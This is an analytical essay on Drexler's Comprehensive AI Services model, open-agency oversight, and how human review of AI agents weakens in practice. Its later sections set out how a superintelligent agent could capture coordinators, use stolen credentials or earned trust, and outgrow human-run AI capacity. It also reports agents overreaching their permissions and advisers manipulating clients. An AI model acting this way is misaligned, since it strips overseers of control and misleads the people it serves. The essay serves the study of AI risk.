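Hurricane forecasting shows how good a narrow AI system can be. Google DeepMind has built a weather model that predicts the path and strength of tropical storms. In June 2025 the company reported that, in tests on storms from the previous two years, the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's path were on average 140 kilometres more accurate than those of the leading European weather model. The European model, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, is also a specialist, so the result doesn't show that a general AI system would do worse.

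In mathematics and programming, general models have taken over work that one might have expected specialised services to do. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard, reading the problems and writing the proofs in ordinary language, though Google DeepMind had given its model extra mathematical training. In software, the evaluation organisation METR reported in March 2025 that the best general models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people about an hour. The length of task that models could complete at that success rate had doubled roughly every seven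 months since 2019.

None of these cases compares a specialist with a general model on the same problems and budget, but they suggest a rough pattern. Specialists seem strongest where the data have an unusual form and every prediction gets a clear score, as in weather forecasting. General models lead where the work draws on many fields and is mostly in text or code. Much of a ministry's work is of the second kind, which counts against relying on a catalogue of narrow products.

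*Reading Room*, Personal Learnings' collection of notes on AI articles, describes a December 2025 study from Google and MIT which found that adding agents can make performance worse, because coordination work grows faster than capability. Thirty agents that all talk to one another form 435 pairs, but they need only thirty connections if they all report to one coordinator. According to the same notes, teams that run dozens or hundreds of agents have settled on simple agents and a capable coordinator, arranged in two strict levels. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits Drexler's picture of orchestration fairly well. This structure also makes the coordinator more important, and therefore more dangerous if it goes wrong.

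### One model in many roles

Many current AI "services" are the same model with different instructions. Suppose a hospital buys a translator, a scheduling assistant and a program that summarises patients' records, and all three pass their work to the same language model. Whether the hospital has three services or one depends on whether we count roles or models.

Both sides can claim this as support. Ngo was right that shared faculties would be cheaper in one system, and Drexler was right that people would still divide the work into roles. But a hurricane model cannot negotiate a contract whatever anyone tells it to do, while a general model working as the hospital's translator could start planning as soon as somebody changed its instructions. (Copies of one model may also share the same faults, which matters for whether they would collude.)

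This puts present systems on the powerful side of Ngo's dilemma. Services can compete because many of them contain a general model, and the same fact lets Soares argue that one of these systems now holds much of the general intelligence that was supposed to be spread among them. Each role still has its own task, memory, permissions and budget. These differences can matter a great deal, as they do for human employees with similar abilities and different jobs.

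### What it would cost to stop at tools

If competition favours general agents, people could still decide not to build them. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated what that decision would cost. The report compares a Tool World, where AI only helps human workers, with an Agent World, where AI systems can replace workers and researchers and make copies of themselves. Output Y in the two worlds is

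Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωM))^0.65

where K is capital, A the level of technology and L the number of human workers. M is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many people each agent can replace, which Sytsma varied from 1 to 10. Because M can grow much faster than the human population, so can output. Agents also add to the number of researchers, which raises A.

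Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions for the years 2025 to 2045. The economy grew by an average of 5.8 per cent a year in Agent World and 2.0 per cent in Tool World. By 2045 Agent World's output was on average 3.55 times Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. At the median growth rates of 4.6 and 2.0 per cent, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times as large after twenty years. In about 2 per cent of runs, Tool World came out ahead.

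Agent World also benefits from the very generous assumption that developers have already solved the problem of keeping agents safe. Even so, Sytsma calculates that staying with tools until 2045 would be worthwhile if the safety or other benefits were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output, depending on how much society dislikes risk. Avoiding a serious chance of catastrophe would be worth more than that. But the benefits of waiting go to everyone, while a company that deploys agents first keeps much of the profit. The report also values starting self-replication a year earlier at about 60 per cent of annual output, which is a strong incentive to hurry.

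Tool World's slow growth is a weaker objection to CAIS than it seems, because Sytsma defines Tool World as a world where the human population limits production and research. Drexler's services can automate both, so an economy that ran on them might grow much more like Agent World. The model estimates how much growth is lost by keeping people involved in the work, but it doesn't test whether dividing the work among separate systems also slows growth.

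The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks governments should decide deliberately whether general agents replace separate services. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he says the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties, under rules that get stricter as the risk grows. These include a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a very capable general adviser that cannot act by itself. For wider tasks, he would combine such systems into larger ones that people can monitor, and he cites Drexler's model as an example.

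He proposes to enforce this partly through liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if no one could prove negligence, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. Developers who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive would face ordinary liability. Governments would also cap computing power, starting at 10²⁷ operations in total for any model's output and 10²⁰ operations per second while it runs. When he wrote, no developer had used as many as 10²⁷ operations to train a model. He thinks inspectors could verify compliance because few companies make the specialised chips.

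Aguirre admits that the three properties are hard to keep apart. A very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous, and the caps will get harder to maintain as chips and algorithms improve. The first problem has become more pressing in the last two years because companies now sell general models that work for hours by themselves. Limiting AI to tools would now mean removing abilities from products people already use.

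There is also some tension between his caps on computing power and the architecture he recommends. He hopes the caps will push developers towards modular systems, which take more engineering effort than one large network. But Drexler argues in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that such limits are less effective when many small models can do the work of a large one. A developer who reached the cap could divide the work among a hundred smaller models and a coordinator, and regulators would have to decide whether to count them as one system.

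## Who directs the services

A coordinator can use a hundred small models to carry out a plan that none of them has. Suppose it rents computing power from one service for a week, has another write to a supplier and asks a third to test a program. All three jobs soon end, but the coordinator can order them again, and it can keep the computing power for ten years by renewing the lease each week. Time limits on the services therefore don't limit how long the whole project lasts, so the coordinator is the most important part to control.

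### Ngo's overseer

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo assumes for the sake of argument that developers have built many powerful, bounded services. Something must still combine them for tasks that nobody has done before. Ngo calls a system trained to do this an overseer, and thinks it would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning. Its training would probably also need very long episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task that the training process then scores. A system trained only on five-minute tasks is unlikely to be good at running a five-year project. The overseer would also have power over the other services, because it would allocate them.

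CAIS works only if some combination of services can do almost any complex task. If so, some combination can do almost anything the overseer might want for itself, and an overseer with its own goals could pursue them through services that have no goals. If no combination is that capable, CAIS fails and developers will build something else.

Drexler expects services not to seek power mainly because their tasks are short. That reason doesn't apply to an overseer, whose task is long, so Ngo's argument is strong even though he doesn't claim that training would necessarily give an overseer its own goals.

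There is some experimental evidence that AI agents can behave well individually but worse as a team, and that tests of individual agents can miss this. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a 2026 study in which teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone, even though every agent had passed the company's tests for single agents. The study used twelve simulated scenarios, ten in a consultancy and two in a software team. The researchers gave the teams their business goals, so the study doesn't show that a coordinator would develop goals of its own.

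Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services. He thought their real disagreement would then be about whether a divided overseer could compete with an undivided one. Four years later, Drexler proposed this kind of division.

### The open agency

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) splits the coordinator's work into four stages. Several AI models propose plans, and people choose one with the help of other models that criticise and compare the proposals. Specialised agents then carry out the steps, each with a schedule and a budget. Separate systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler adds that systems should compete at each stage, for example to find faults in a plan or to deliver a result on time.

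A single agent that does all of this can hide its real plan. In an open agency, the plan must be written down because other systems have to carry it out, and people can reject a plan they find badly explained. The goal is part of the prompt, so people can change it just by writing a new prompt. Drexler models this on the way large human organisations work. He points out in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that people have sent spacecraft to the Moon although nobody involved understood every part of the project.

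The four stages are roles, and Drexler allows the same very capable model to fill any or all of them. This partly answers Ngo, since a planner can have all the broad knowledge an overseer needs, yet its task ends when it delivers the plan. The long-term goal then belongs to the people who commissioned the plan. But this depends heavily on those people making real choices, and on the proposers and critics not colluding.

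A commenter on Drexler's post doubted that choosing among proposals gives people much influence. A choice among N proposals conveys at most

log₂ N bits

of information about what the chooser wants. Even if someone could read four billion proposals, choosing one would convey only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a plan for an advanced task contains thousands of bytes at the very least. A choice among three plans conveys about 1.6 bits. Almost everything in the plan would come from the planners. The commenter suggested that people should instead compare drafts two at a time while the planners revise them, since each comparison adds another bit.

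This is a good objection to the idea that people steer only by choosing, but they also steer through the prompt, which can include budgets, precedents and rough sketches of what they want. Rejecting a plan takes only one bit of information, so an open agency may be better at letting people stop a bad plan than at giving them exactly the plan they would have wanted.

Another commenter pointed out that companies, ant colonies and totalitarian regimes all have many parts and can still be very hard to turn away from their goals. Developers could also give a single agent a budget, a deadline and a person who must approve its plans. Dividing the work gives people places to intervene, which are more useful for some tasks than others, but it doesn't by itself keep people in control.

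### A cancer drug in four stages

Drexler says drug development suits an open agency but doesn't work through an example. A drug programme in the hypothetical country, with the roles his 2019 report lists for biomedical research, might go as follows.

The health ministry wants a drug for pancreatic cancer within ten years. It writes down the goal, a budget and some limits, such as no trials on children. Planning systems from several suppliers each propose a plan. One plan would block a protein that the tumours need, another would train patients' immune cells, and a third would test drugs that doctors already use for other diseases. The ministry can reject all the plans and ask for new ones, or drop the project.

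Critic systems then examine the plans. One checks the chemistry and another looks for hidden costs. A third, which Drexler suggests specifically for medical research, describes how each plan would probably affect people. A committee of doctors, patients and officials reads the best three plans along with the criticisms. It can reject them all, send one back for changes, or approve one. If it approves the immune-cell plan but funds only the first year, it can later refuse to fund the second.

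Next, specialised services carry out the plan. Some design ways to alter the cells, some predict side effects, and others run laboratory robots or write up measurements. Each works under an order that sets a budget and an end date, and none can authorise the next step. An ethics board can refuse the animal experiments, the regulator can refuse to allow a trial in humans, doctors can decline to enrol a patient, and any patient can decline to take part. Drexler notes that law and institutional rules already require people to oversee medical research, so a developer who left out that oversight would not have completed the task.

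Monitoring systems compare spending and results with the plan and report to the committee and the regulator. If they report liver damage in four of the first sixty patients, the trial's safety board can stop the trial, and the committee can switch to one of the rejected plans or replace a system it no longer trusts. Even if the trial succeeds, the regulator can refuse to license the drug, and hospitals can refuse to buy it.

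People can therefore stop the programme at many points, and no service needs the long-term goal of curing cancer. But almost everything these people know about the programme comes from AI systems. Refusing can also be difficult. If the planners estimate that their drug will save 5,000 lives a year, a committee member who votes against it will have to explain why, and may have only a vague worry as a reason.

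### Speed and strategy

Drexler expects senior people to keep the power to refuse, because speed matters mainly in tactical decisions. A person who has to approve every shot from a missile defence system, or every trade in a fast financial market, will lose to an opponent who lets machines decide. Strategic decisions guide action over months or years, so their quality matters more than their speed. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer excellent options for a person to choose from.

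Drexler gives the example of American nuclear strategy, which provides for a very rapid counterstrike but which people have planned and revised over decades. In the same way, people could decide in advance how their AI systems may respond to an emergency. When time is short, a leader could glance at a list of good options and make a "gut choice". Drexler concludes that handing AI systems decisions at higher and higher levels would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits, so senior people will keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged".

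This seems right for the cancer programme. If the committee takes a month to choose a plan, the delay adds less than 1 per cent to the length of a ten-year project.

The argument for having people direct the services is less convincing in a conflict. Suppose a country's cyber-defence services need ten minutes to analyse an attack and officials need another fifty to choose a response. An attacker that takes ten minutes to change its methods, and doesn't wait for people to decide, could do so six times by the time of the first response. Even without the officials, an open agency is slower than a single agent because proposals and criticisms have to pass between systems. Two rival countries therefore each have a reason to automate slightly more than the other, until their defences are fully automated.

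Drexler answers that events will rarely require a new strategy at superhuman speed, especially for leaders who have had superhuman advice. That may be true of accidents and ordinary crises, but a hostile superintelligent agent could choose when and how to surprise those leaders, and would presumably choose a situation that the approved strategies didn't cover. Leaders could give their systems more freedom in extraordinary circumstances, as Drexler suggests, but the systems would then be making strategic decisions when the stakes were highest.

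### Advice and acceptance

Having time to choose helps little if the advice is manipulative. Drexler accepts that a superhuman adviser trained only to get good results would probably misrepresent drawbacks and risks to make people follow its advice. He argues that developers can remove this incentive by changing what they reward.

Let V(p) be the value of plan p if the client carries it out, and let A(p, m) be the probability that the client accepts it after reading message m. If a refused plan is worth nothing, an adviser that aims at results will maximise

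A(p, m) × V(p)

and can gain by choosing a more persuasive message. Drexler wants advisers that maximise the expected result on the assumption that the client accepts, which is just

V(p)

The message has dropped out, so there is nothing to gain from persuasion.

Suppose the best cancer plan is worth 10 and the committee has a 50 per cent chance of accepting an honest account of it. A worse plan is worth 8, but a frightening account of it has a 90 per cent chance of being accepted. The first kind of adviser multiplies each plan's value by its chance of acceptance, which gives 5 for the best plan and 7.2 for the worse one, so it recommends the worse plan and gives the frightening account. The second kind ignores the chance of acceptance and recommends the best plan. Drexler adds that an adviser should offer several options and leave out only those that are worse than another option in some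 respect and better in none. The committee can then decide how to weigh survival against side effects.

The reasoning is sound, but a developer could easily implement it badly. V(p) has to come from an assessment of the plan that doesn't depend on who accepts it. If developers used the average result among clients who accepted, an adviser could raise its score by discouraging the clients with the hardest problems, as a surgeon can improve a survival rate by turning away the sickest patients. If developers waited to see how each plan turned out before scoring it, they would recreate the long path from answer to score that Everitt and colleagues warned about.

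Drexler also thinks competition for customers will often favour systems that manipulate people over honest advisers, unless something counteracts it. The most successful advisers may be the most appealing ones, just as false news stories often attract the most readers. His view is a large concession, because the whole case for human choice relies on people getting accurate advice.

There is some evidence that AI agents can lead people's choices. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a trial by Anthropic researchers on how agents affect experts' decisions about research. In 86 per cent of cases, participants chose the option that their agent had secret instructions to favour. The report doesn't give the rate at which people would have chosen that option anyway, so it is unclear how much of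 this was due to the agents' influence. But a committee that almost always adopts its adviser's preferred plan has little control, even if it votes every time.

### The executive with nothing to add

People might also hand strategic decisions to AI systems that are better at making them. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive. It combines the systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and may give it an endless goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

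The distinction between strategy and tactics doesn't help here, because speed plays no part in this example. If the executive overruled the AI twenty times in a year and did worse in fifteen of them, the board would have good evidence that the company should stop paying for her judgement. Drexler thinks people will hesitate to hand over control unless they are highly confident that AI systems will consistently choose what people want. A long record of good decisions could produce that confidence, even though it would reveal little about how the system would behave in a new situation.

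Drexler's better reply is that people decide what the services should achieve. He argues that human oversight is "a source of value" in design work because the purpose of the work is to give people what they want. Skill in chemistry can't settle whether patients would prefer three more months of life or fewer side effects. A company with a single measure of success, such as its share price, has less need for this kind of judgement, so executives and traders may lose control earlier than health committees.

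*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, applies a similar argument to society as a whole. They think ordinary incentives could cause people to lose influence over the economy, the state and other important systems, even without a sudden takeover or any single great advance in AI. For example, one company replaces its executive with an AI system, and its competitors follow. Ministries let AI systems draft their budgets and then stop rewriting the drafts. Each step looks reasonable, but an institution that no longer needs people's work has less reason to listen to them. A company or ministry that reversed course alone would fall behind.

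*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This is a weakness in versions where AI undermines economic and political systems so badly that they may collapse, since a collapse would probably also disrupt the chip factories and power stations that AI needs. It matters less for the hypothetical country, whose institutions could keep working well by their own measures. All the points of refusal in the cancer programme could still exist on paper after people had stopped using them. If a superintelligent agent then became the coordinator, it might meet no resistance.

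### How closely people still check

Programmers have probably had the most practice at reviewing AI agents' work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviewing period, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on particular lines of code, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last.

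Yu and colleagues think approval rates most likely rose because reviewers approved changes out of habit as their workload grew. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, and the typical change didn't get smaller. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule out that the agents had become better programmers, because they had no direct measure of the code's quality. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, reviewers approved only 42.4 per cent of changes.

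People also approve things they shouldn't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents sometimes tried to do more than their task called for. In an initial sample of 94 people, those who had to approve each step allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40.3 per cent. Another group wrote rules for the agent in advance, and this arrangement blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval. That group had only 16 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result is discouraging for Drexler's idea that people can approve a strategy beforehand and let AI systems handle the emergencies.

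Many users stop looking at permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, which can spare a user hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 the request was uninformative. For example, permission to run a file called setup.py sounds routine but allows whatever code the file contains. These reports can't show how often review works, because people rarely report cases where nothing goes wrong.

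Experienced users may be changing how they supervise their AI agents rather than giving up on supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that these users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. It also cites a Microsoft proposal to send people only the uncertain or high-impact actions. People would have much less to review, but whatever sorts the actions would determine which ones they can refuse.

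AI companies have gone furthest in delegating work to AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development "led" by AI rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. "Led" means that agents do most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Since the systems flag only one or two records in a thousand, people review roughly one in a million of all records, or fewer. Oversight therefore depends heavily on the automatic monitors, which Pistillo and colleagues note have gaps and may share blind spots with the agents.

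Monitoring can also be too slow even when it works. In one OpenAI incident, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Drexler is right that people can monitor a process without slowing it down, but the process then continues while they decide what to do.

So far, AI companies have divided the work roughly as Drexler predicted, with people setting the general direction and making the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. But the companies have a strong incentive to automate more of the work. Anthropic found that its Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, so removing the wait could make them up to five times faster. Pistillo and colleagues, who want governments to monitor this automation, report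 that the leading companies expect AI agents to develop their successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

Organizations can test whether people are really making the decisions left to them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that an agent has more autonomy than the official policy allows if people approve its actions as a formality. It recommends recording how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and sometimes giving them a seriously wrong proposal, with the action blocked, to see if they notice. American airport security similarly tests screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents at the leading companies.

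## How a superintelligence could build its own services or capture existing ones

Officials who approve plans out of habit would make it easier for a superintelligent agent to take over a country's services. But the agent might not need those services at all if it could make its own. The objection to CAIS runs as follows:

1. Whatever services people can build with AI, a superintelligent agent can build too.
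2. The agent can coordinate its services at least as well as people coordinate theirs.
3. So the services give people no lasting advantage over the agent.
4. The services that people already run may also become the agent's instruments.

### What Drexler concedes

Drexler accepts most of the objection's claims about ability. He treats "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as effectively the same as "general" in AGI, since comprehensive services can do whatever a general agent can. He thinks anyone who expects an agent to offer more than these services has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. Conversely, an agent that can improve itself to a superintelligent level must be able to design, train and test AI systems, so it could also produce planners and network defenders like the ones people already have.

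His model includes dangerous services, such as building agents whose goals conflict with people's. He expects somebody to build such an agent unless others actively prevent it, so his case for CAIS can't depend on the agent never appearing.

He says less about whether an agent would coordinate services better than people do. He counts coordination as one more service, so people would have superhuman help with it. But a single agent wouldn't have to wait for people to read proposals, as an open agency does, so it would probably have a clear advantage in a contest that lasts minutes and a much smaller one in a ten-year project.

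Drexler rejects the inference that a superintelligence able to build the same AI services as people would be as powerful as they are. Its power would also depend on how many services it had built, and by when. Two countries may both know how to make the same fighter aircraft, while one has five hundred of them and the other has only the drawings. A new agent would similarly start with the ability to build services but without the services themselves. People would start with more services and more time to build them, but they might not keep that advantage.

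However, the agent would mainly need services that earn money, persuade people, break into computer networks and make plans, not the whole catalogue. Most of the hypothetical country's services do work such as reading scans or designing bridges, and few of those would help in a struggle for control. The country's advantage therefore depends on its defensive services, which may be a small part of the several thousand it has.

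### Four ways to get services

If the agent builds its own services, it needs computing power above all. Drexler expects access to large-scale machines to be critical for anyone competing in AI development. The agent might design a better network defender than anyone else, but it would still have to train it and run enough copies. It would also need data, some of which is hard to get without customers, such as the tumour images that hospitals collect from their patients every day.

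Copying a service takes far fewer resources than building one. Every new surgeon needs years of training, but Drexler points out that developers can reproduce a skill learned by a machine as easily as downloading software. An agent that got hold of an existing service could skip the training, though it would still need computers to run the copy.

Buying or hiring AI services takes money and a willing supplier. A superintelligent agent could presumably earn the money by selling useful work. Drexler calls AI services neutral in their potential applications, so a service that finds software flaws will work for an attacker as well as for a bank. But a hired service belongs to its supplier, who may notice what the customer is doing and cancel the contract.

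An agent could also wait until people trust it enough to hand it authority. Ngo's example was a company that no longer needs its chief executive. Drexler sees "enormous scope" for AI systems to please the people they harm. He is thinking of addictive games and flattering news feeds, but an agent could also please ministers by telling them that their policies are working. If an agent really halves deaths from sepsis, the ministry has a good reason to give it the next programme too. This breaks no rules, so security services have nothing to detect. The ministry could in principle take the authority back, but only while it still has people who can do the work or appoint a replacement.

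To seize existing services, a superintelligence would need access to them through stolen credentials, a software flaw or physical control of the machines. Drexler argues that an agent would struggle to take over the world, openly or by stealth, without provoking powerful actors to stop it first. He was discussing an agent that its builders meant to serve human values, but people would have at least as much reason to resist a hostile one. How much the agent could do with stolen credentials depends on the safeguards on authority. A successful break-in would be worse if the services cooperated with the agent.

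Capturing services changes the balance more than building them does, because it also weakens the other side. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of AI capacity and a superintelligence has one of them. To match everyone else by building, it must add 998 units, which nearly doubles the world's total. If it captures existing capacity instead, it needs only 499 units, which leaves each side with 500.

An agent may need to capture even less if it takes over a coordinator, because whoever controls a system that assigns work to all the country's services directs them all. If fifty hospitals and ministries each have their own coordinator, the agent has to take over fifty systems. It could also combine methods, for example by spending its earnings on computing power, or by using the access from a minor contract to get into something more important.

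### Supercapabilities and superpowers

Drexler expects any superintelligence to have supercapabilities, but says that Bostrom's superpowers also require a situation that "may or may not arise", in which one agent substantially exceeds everyone else combined. If C is an agent's capability and C₁ to Cₙ are the capabilities of everyone else, a superpower requires

C > m × (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ)

where m is a number above 1 that stands for "substantially". Suppose a new agent can do ten times as much hacking as any existing system, while defenders run 10,000 existing systems. On this measure, the agent has a thousandth of their combined capability.

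But abilities don't always add up. A thousand club players who vote on each move would probably still lose to the best chess program. If the agent can find a flaw that no defender can find, running more copies of the same defender won't help. Drexler's argument therefore requires other people to have systems of roughly the same quality as the agent, as well as a large combined capability.

He expects them to have such systems because any AI architecture is software that people can train and run as often as they like. An individual system will therefore have peers, and the world's combined AI capacity will greatly exceed its own. He finds it hard to picture one "box" holding more AI capability than the world outside it.

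This is convincing for a design that many organisations possess, but less so for an agent that improves itself in secret or a model that a company has built but not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Wildeford adds that the companies use their models with "like 10,000x" more computing power than outside users do. The number is informal, but the difference in quality is enough to matter. If the dangerous agent arose inside such a company, the hypothetical country's hospitals would be defending themselves with older models.

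An agent might also never face the world's combined capacity. That capacity belongs to competing companies and governments, most of it is busy with other work, and some of it is for hire. To take over a ministry's services, an agent has to overcome only the ministry's defences and any help that arrives in time. It could end human control in one country without holding a superpower in Bostrom's sense.

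Drexler allows that a developer could quickly gain a large lead over its nearest rival by applying AI to AI research. Advantages in areas such as hacking or strategic planning could then be decisive. He thinks this is more likely if the progress depends on tools the developer keeps to itself. Whether the world's combined AI stays ahead of any one system therefore depends on how fast each grows.

### How long a head start lasts

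Ngo predicts that unified agents will eventually overtake services, partly because their internal structure is more efficient. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he adds that they will optimise harder for self-improvement. He doesn't expect international agreements to keep people from building them, because such coordination is hard and humans are generally bad at it. He thinks a superintelligence made of services is significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. But on his view, even if services work as Drexler hopes, people could still be at risk from the unified agents that overtake them.

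Ngo doesn't say how long the overtaking would take, but simple arithmetic shows what it depends on. Let s be the agent's starting share of the world's AI capacity. If the agent's capacity doubles every a months and everyone else's every b months, the agent reaches parity with all the others together after

t = log₂((1 − s) / s) ÷ (1/a − 1/b)

months. Suppose the agent starts with 0.1 per cent. The others then have 999 times as much, so the agent must gain about ten doublings on them. The growth rates in this table are invented for illustration and are not a forecast.

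| Agent doubles every | Everyone else doubles every | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 months | about 27 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | about 80 months |
| 7 months | 8 months | about 46 years |
| 8 months | 8 months | never |

A large head start gives little protection against an opponent that grows much faster. If the agent started with 1 per cent, ten times as much, the 80 months would fall only to 53. But a small difference in growth rates can take decades to matter, so Ngo's argument works only if the agent's advantage in self-improvement is large.

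Such an advantage could come from reinvestment. If an agent reinvests everything it earns in more capacity, while an economy with the same rate of return reinvests half and spends the rest on people, the agent grows twice as fast, which would be enough for the case of four months against eight. Drexler expects civilisations to pursue resources and security too, and to mobilise enormous resources for critical goals. But people would first have to agree that the threat was serious enough to give up other things.

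The faster cases also require extraordinary growth. To reach parity in 27 months, the agent must increase its capacity about 10,000-fold while everyone else's grows tenfold. In the 80-month case, its capacity grows about a millionfold and everyone else's about a thousandfold. Chip factories take years to build, so an agent could hardly achieve this with new hardware alone. It would need much better algorithms or have to capture other people's machines.

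Better algorithms help the agent overtake only if others can't copy them quickly. Suppose everyone's share of the hardware stays fixed, and the agent finds improvements that double its efficiency every two months. If the others copy each improvement after six months, the agent is never more than three doublings ahead, or eight times as efficient. With 0.1 per cent of the hardware, it would never reach 1 per cent of the others' capacity. If it keeps its methods secret, there is no such limit. Drexler's claim that the world will stay ahead therefore depends heavily on how fast discoveries spread.

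The threshold may also be lower or higher than parity with the whole world. If people can use only a tenth of their capacity against the agent, it matches that tenth after 53 months instead of 80 in the slower case, and after 18 instead of 27 in the faster one. If dominance requires ten times everyone else's capacity, the agent takes 106 months in the slower case and 35 in the faster one. People could prepare defences during any of these periods, so even a temporary advantage over the agent might be enough if they used it early.

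### Evidence that progress is speeding up

AI companies provide the best available evidence on growth rates, although they are organisations run by people and not independent agents. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a team from METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team reviewed staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

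The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

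Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable precaution, and competitors would probably do the same. But it means the leading companies deliberately slow the spread of discoveries that would keep the rest of the world close behind them.

Some readers of the assessment drew stronger conclusions. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at roughly twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra added that a "naive extrapolation", in which each speed-up helps cause the next, implies superintelligence within a year. METR's *Review of the "Risks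 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had passed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

The compounding that Cotra describes could stop if some part of the research proved hard to automate. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is worrying, but people outside Anthropic can't check it well because, as Mowshowitz notes, the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

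Public models have also been improving faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, on METR's measure, the length of task that leading models can complete has doubled every four months, compared with about seven months in METR's early 2025 estimate. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Task length isn't the same as AI capacity, so these doubling times can't be used directly in the formula for parity.

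In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is therefore the more reliable figure, and it is also more useful for estimating how long a head start lasts.

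AI's performance on real work inside AI companies looks less impressive than its benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's tasks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated length. If Naam is right, an agent might improve very fast on tests while its ability to run a large project improves more gradually.

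A likely reason for the difference is that developers can train models most effectively where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America describes two tests of judgement from METR's November update. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

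Taking over the management of a country's services would require a lot of judgement, for example about whom to persuade and which project to start, so these results are some evidence that current models would do it badly. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligent agent, which by definition far exceeds people in nearly every domain. Because AI research includes a lot of programming, progress on tasks that computers can check might also help developers overcome current models' weakness in judgement.

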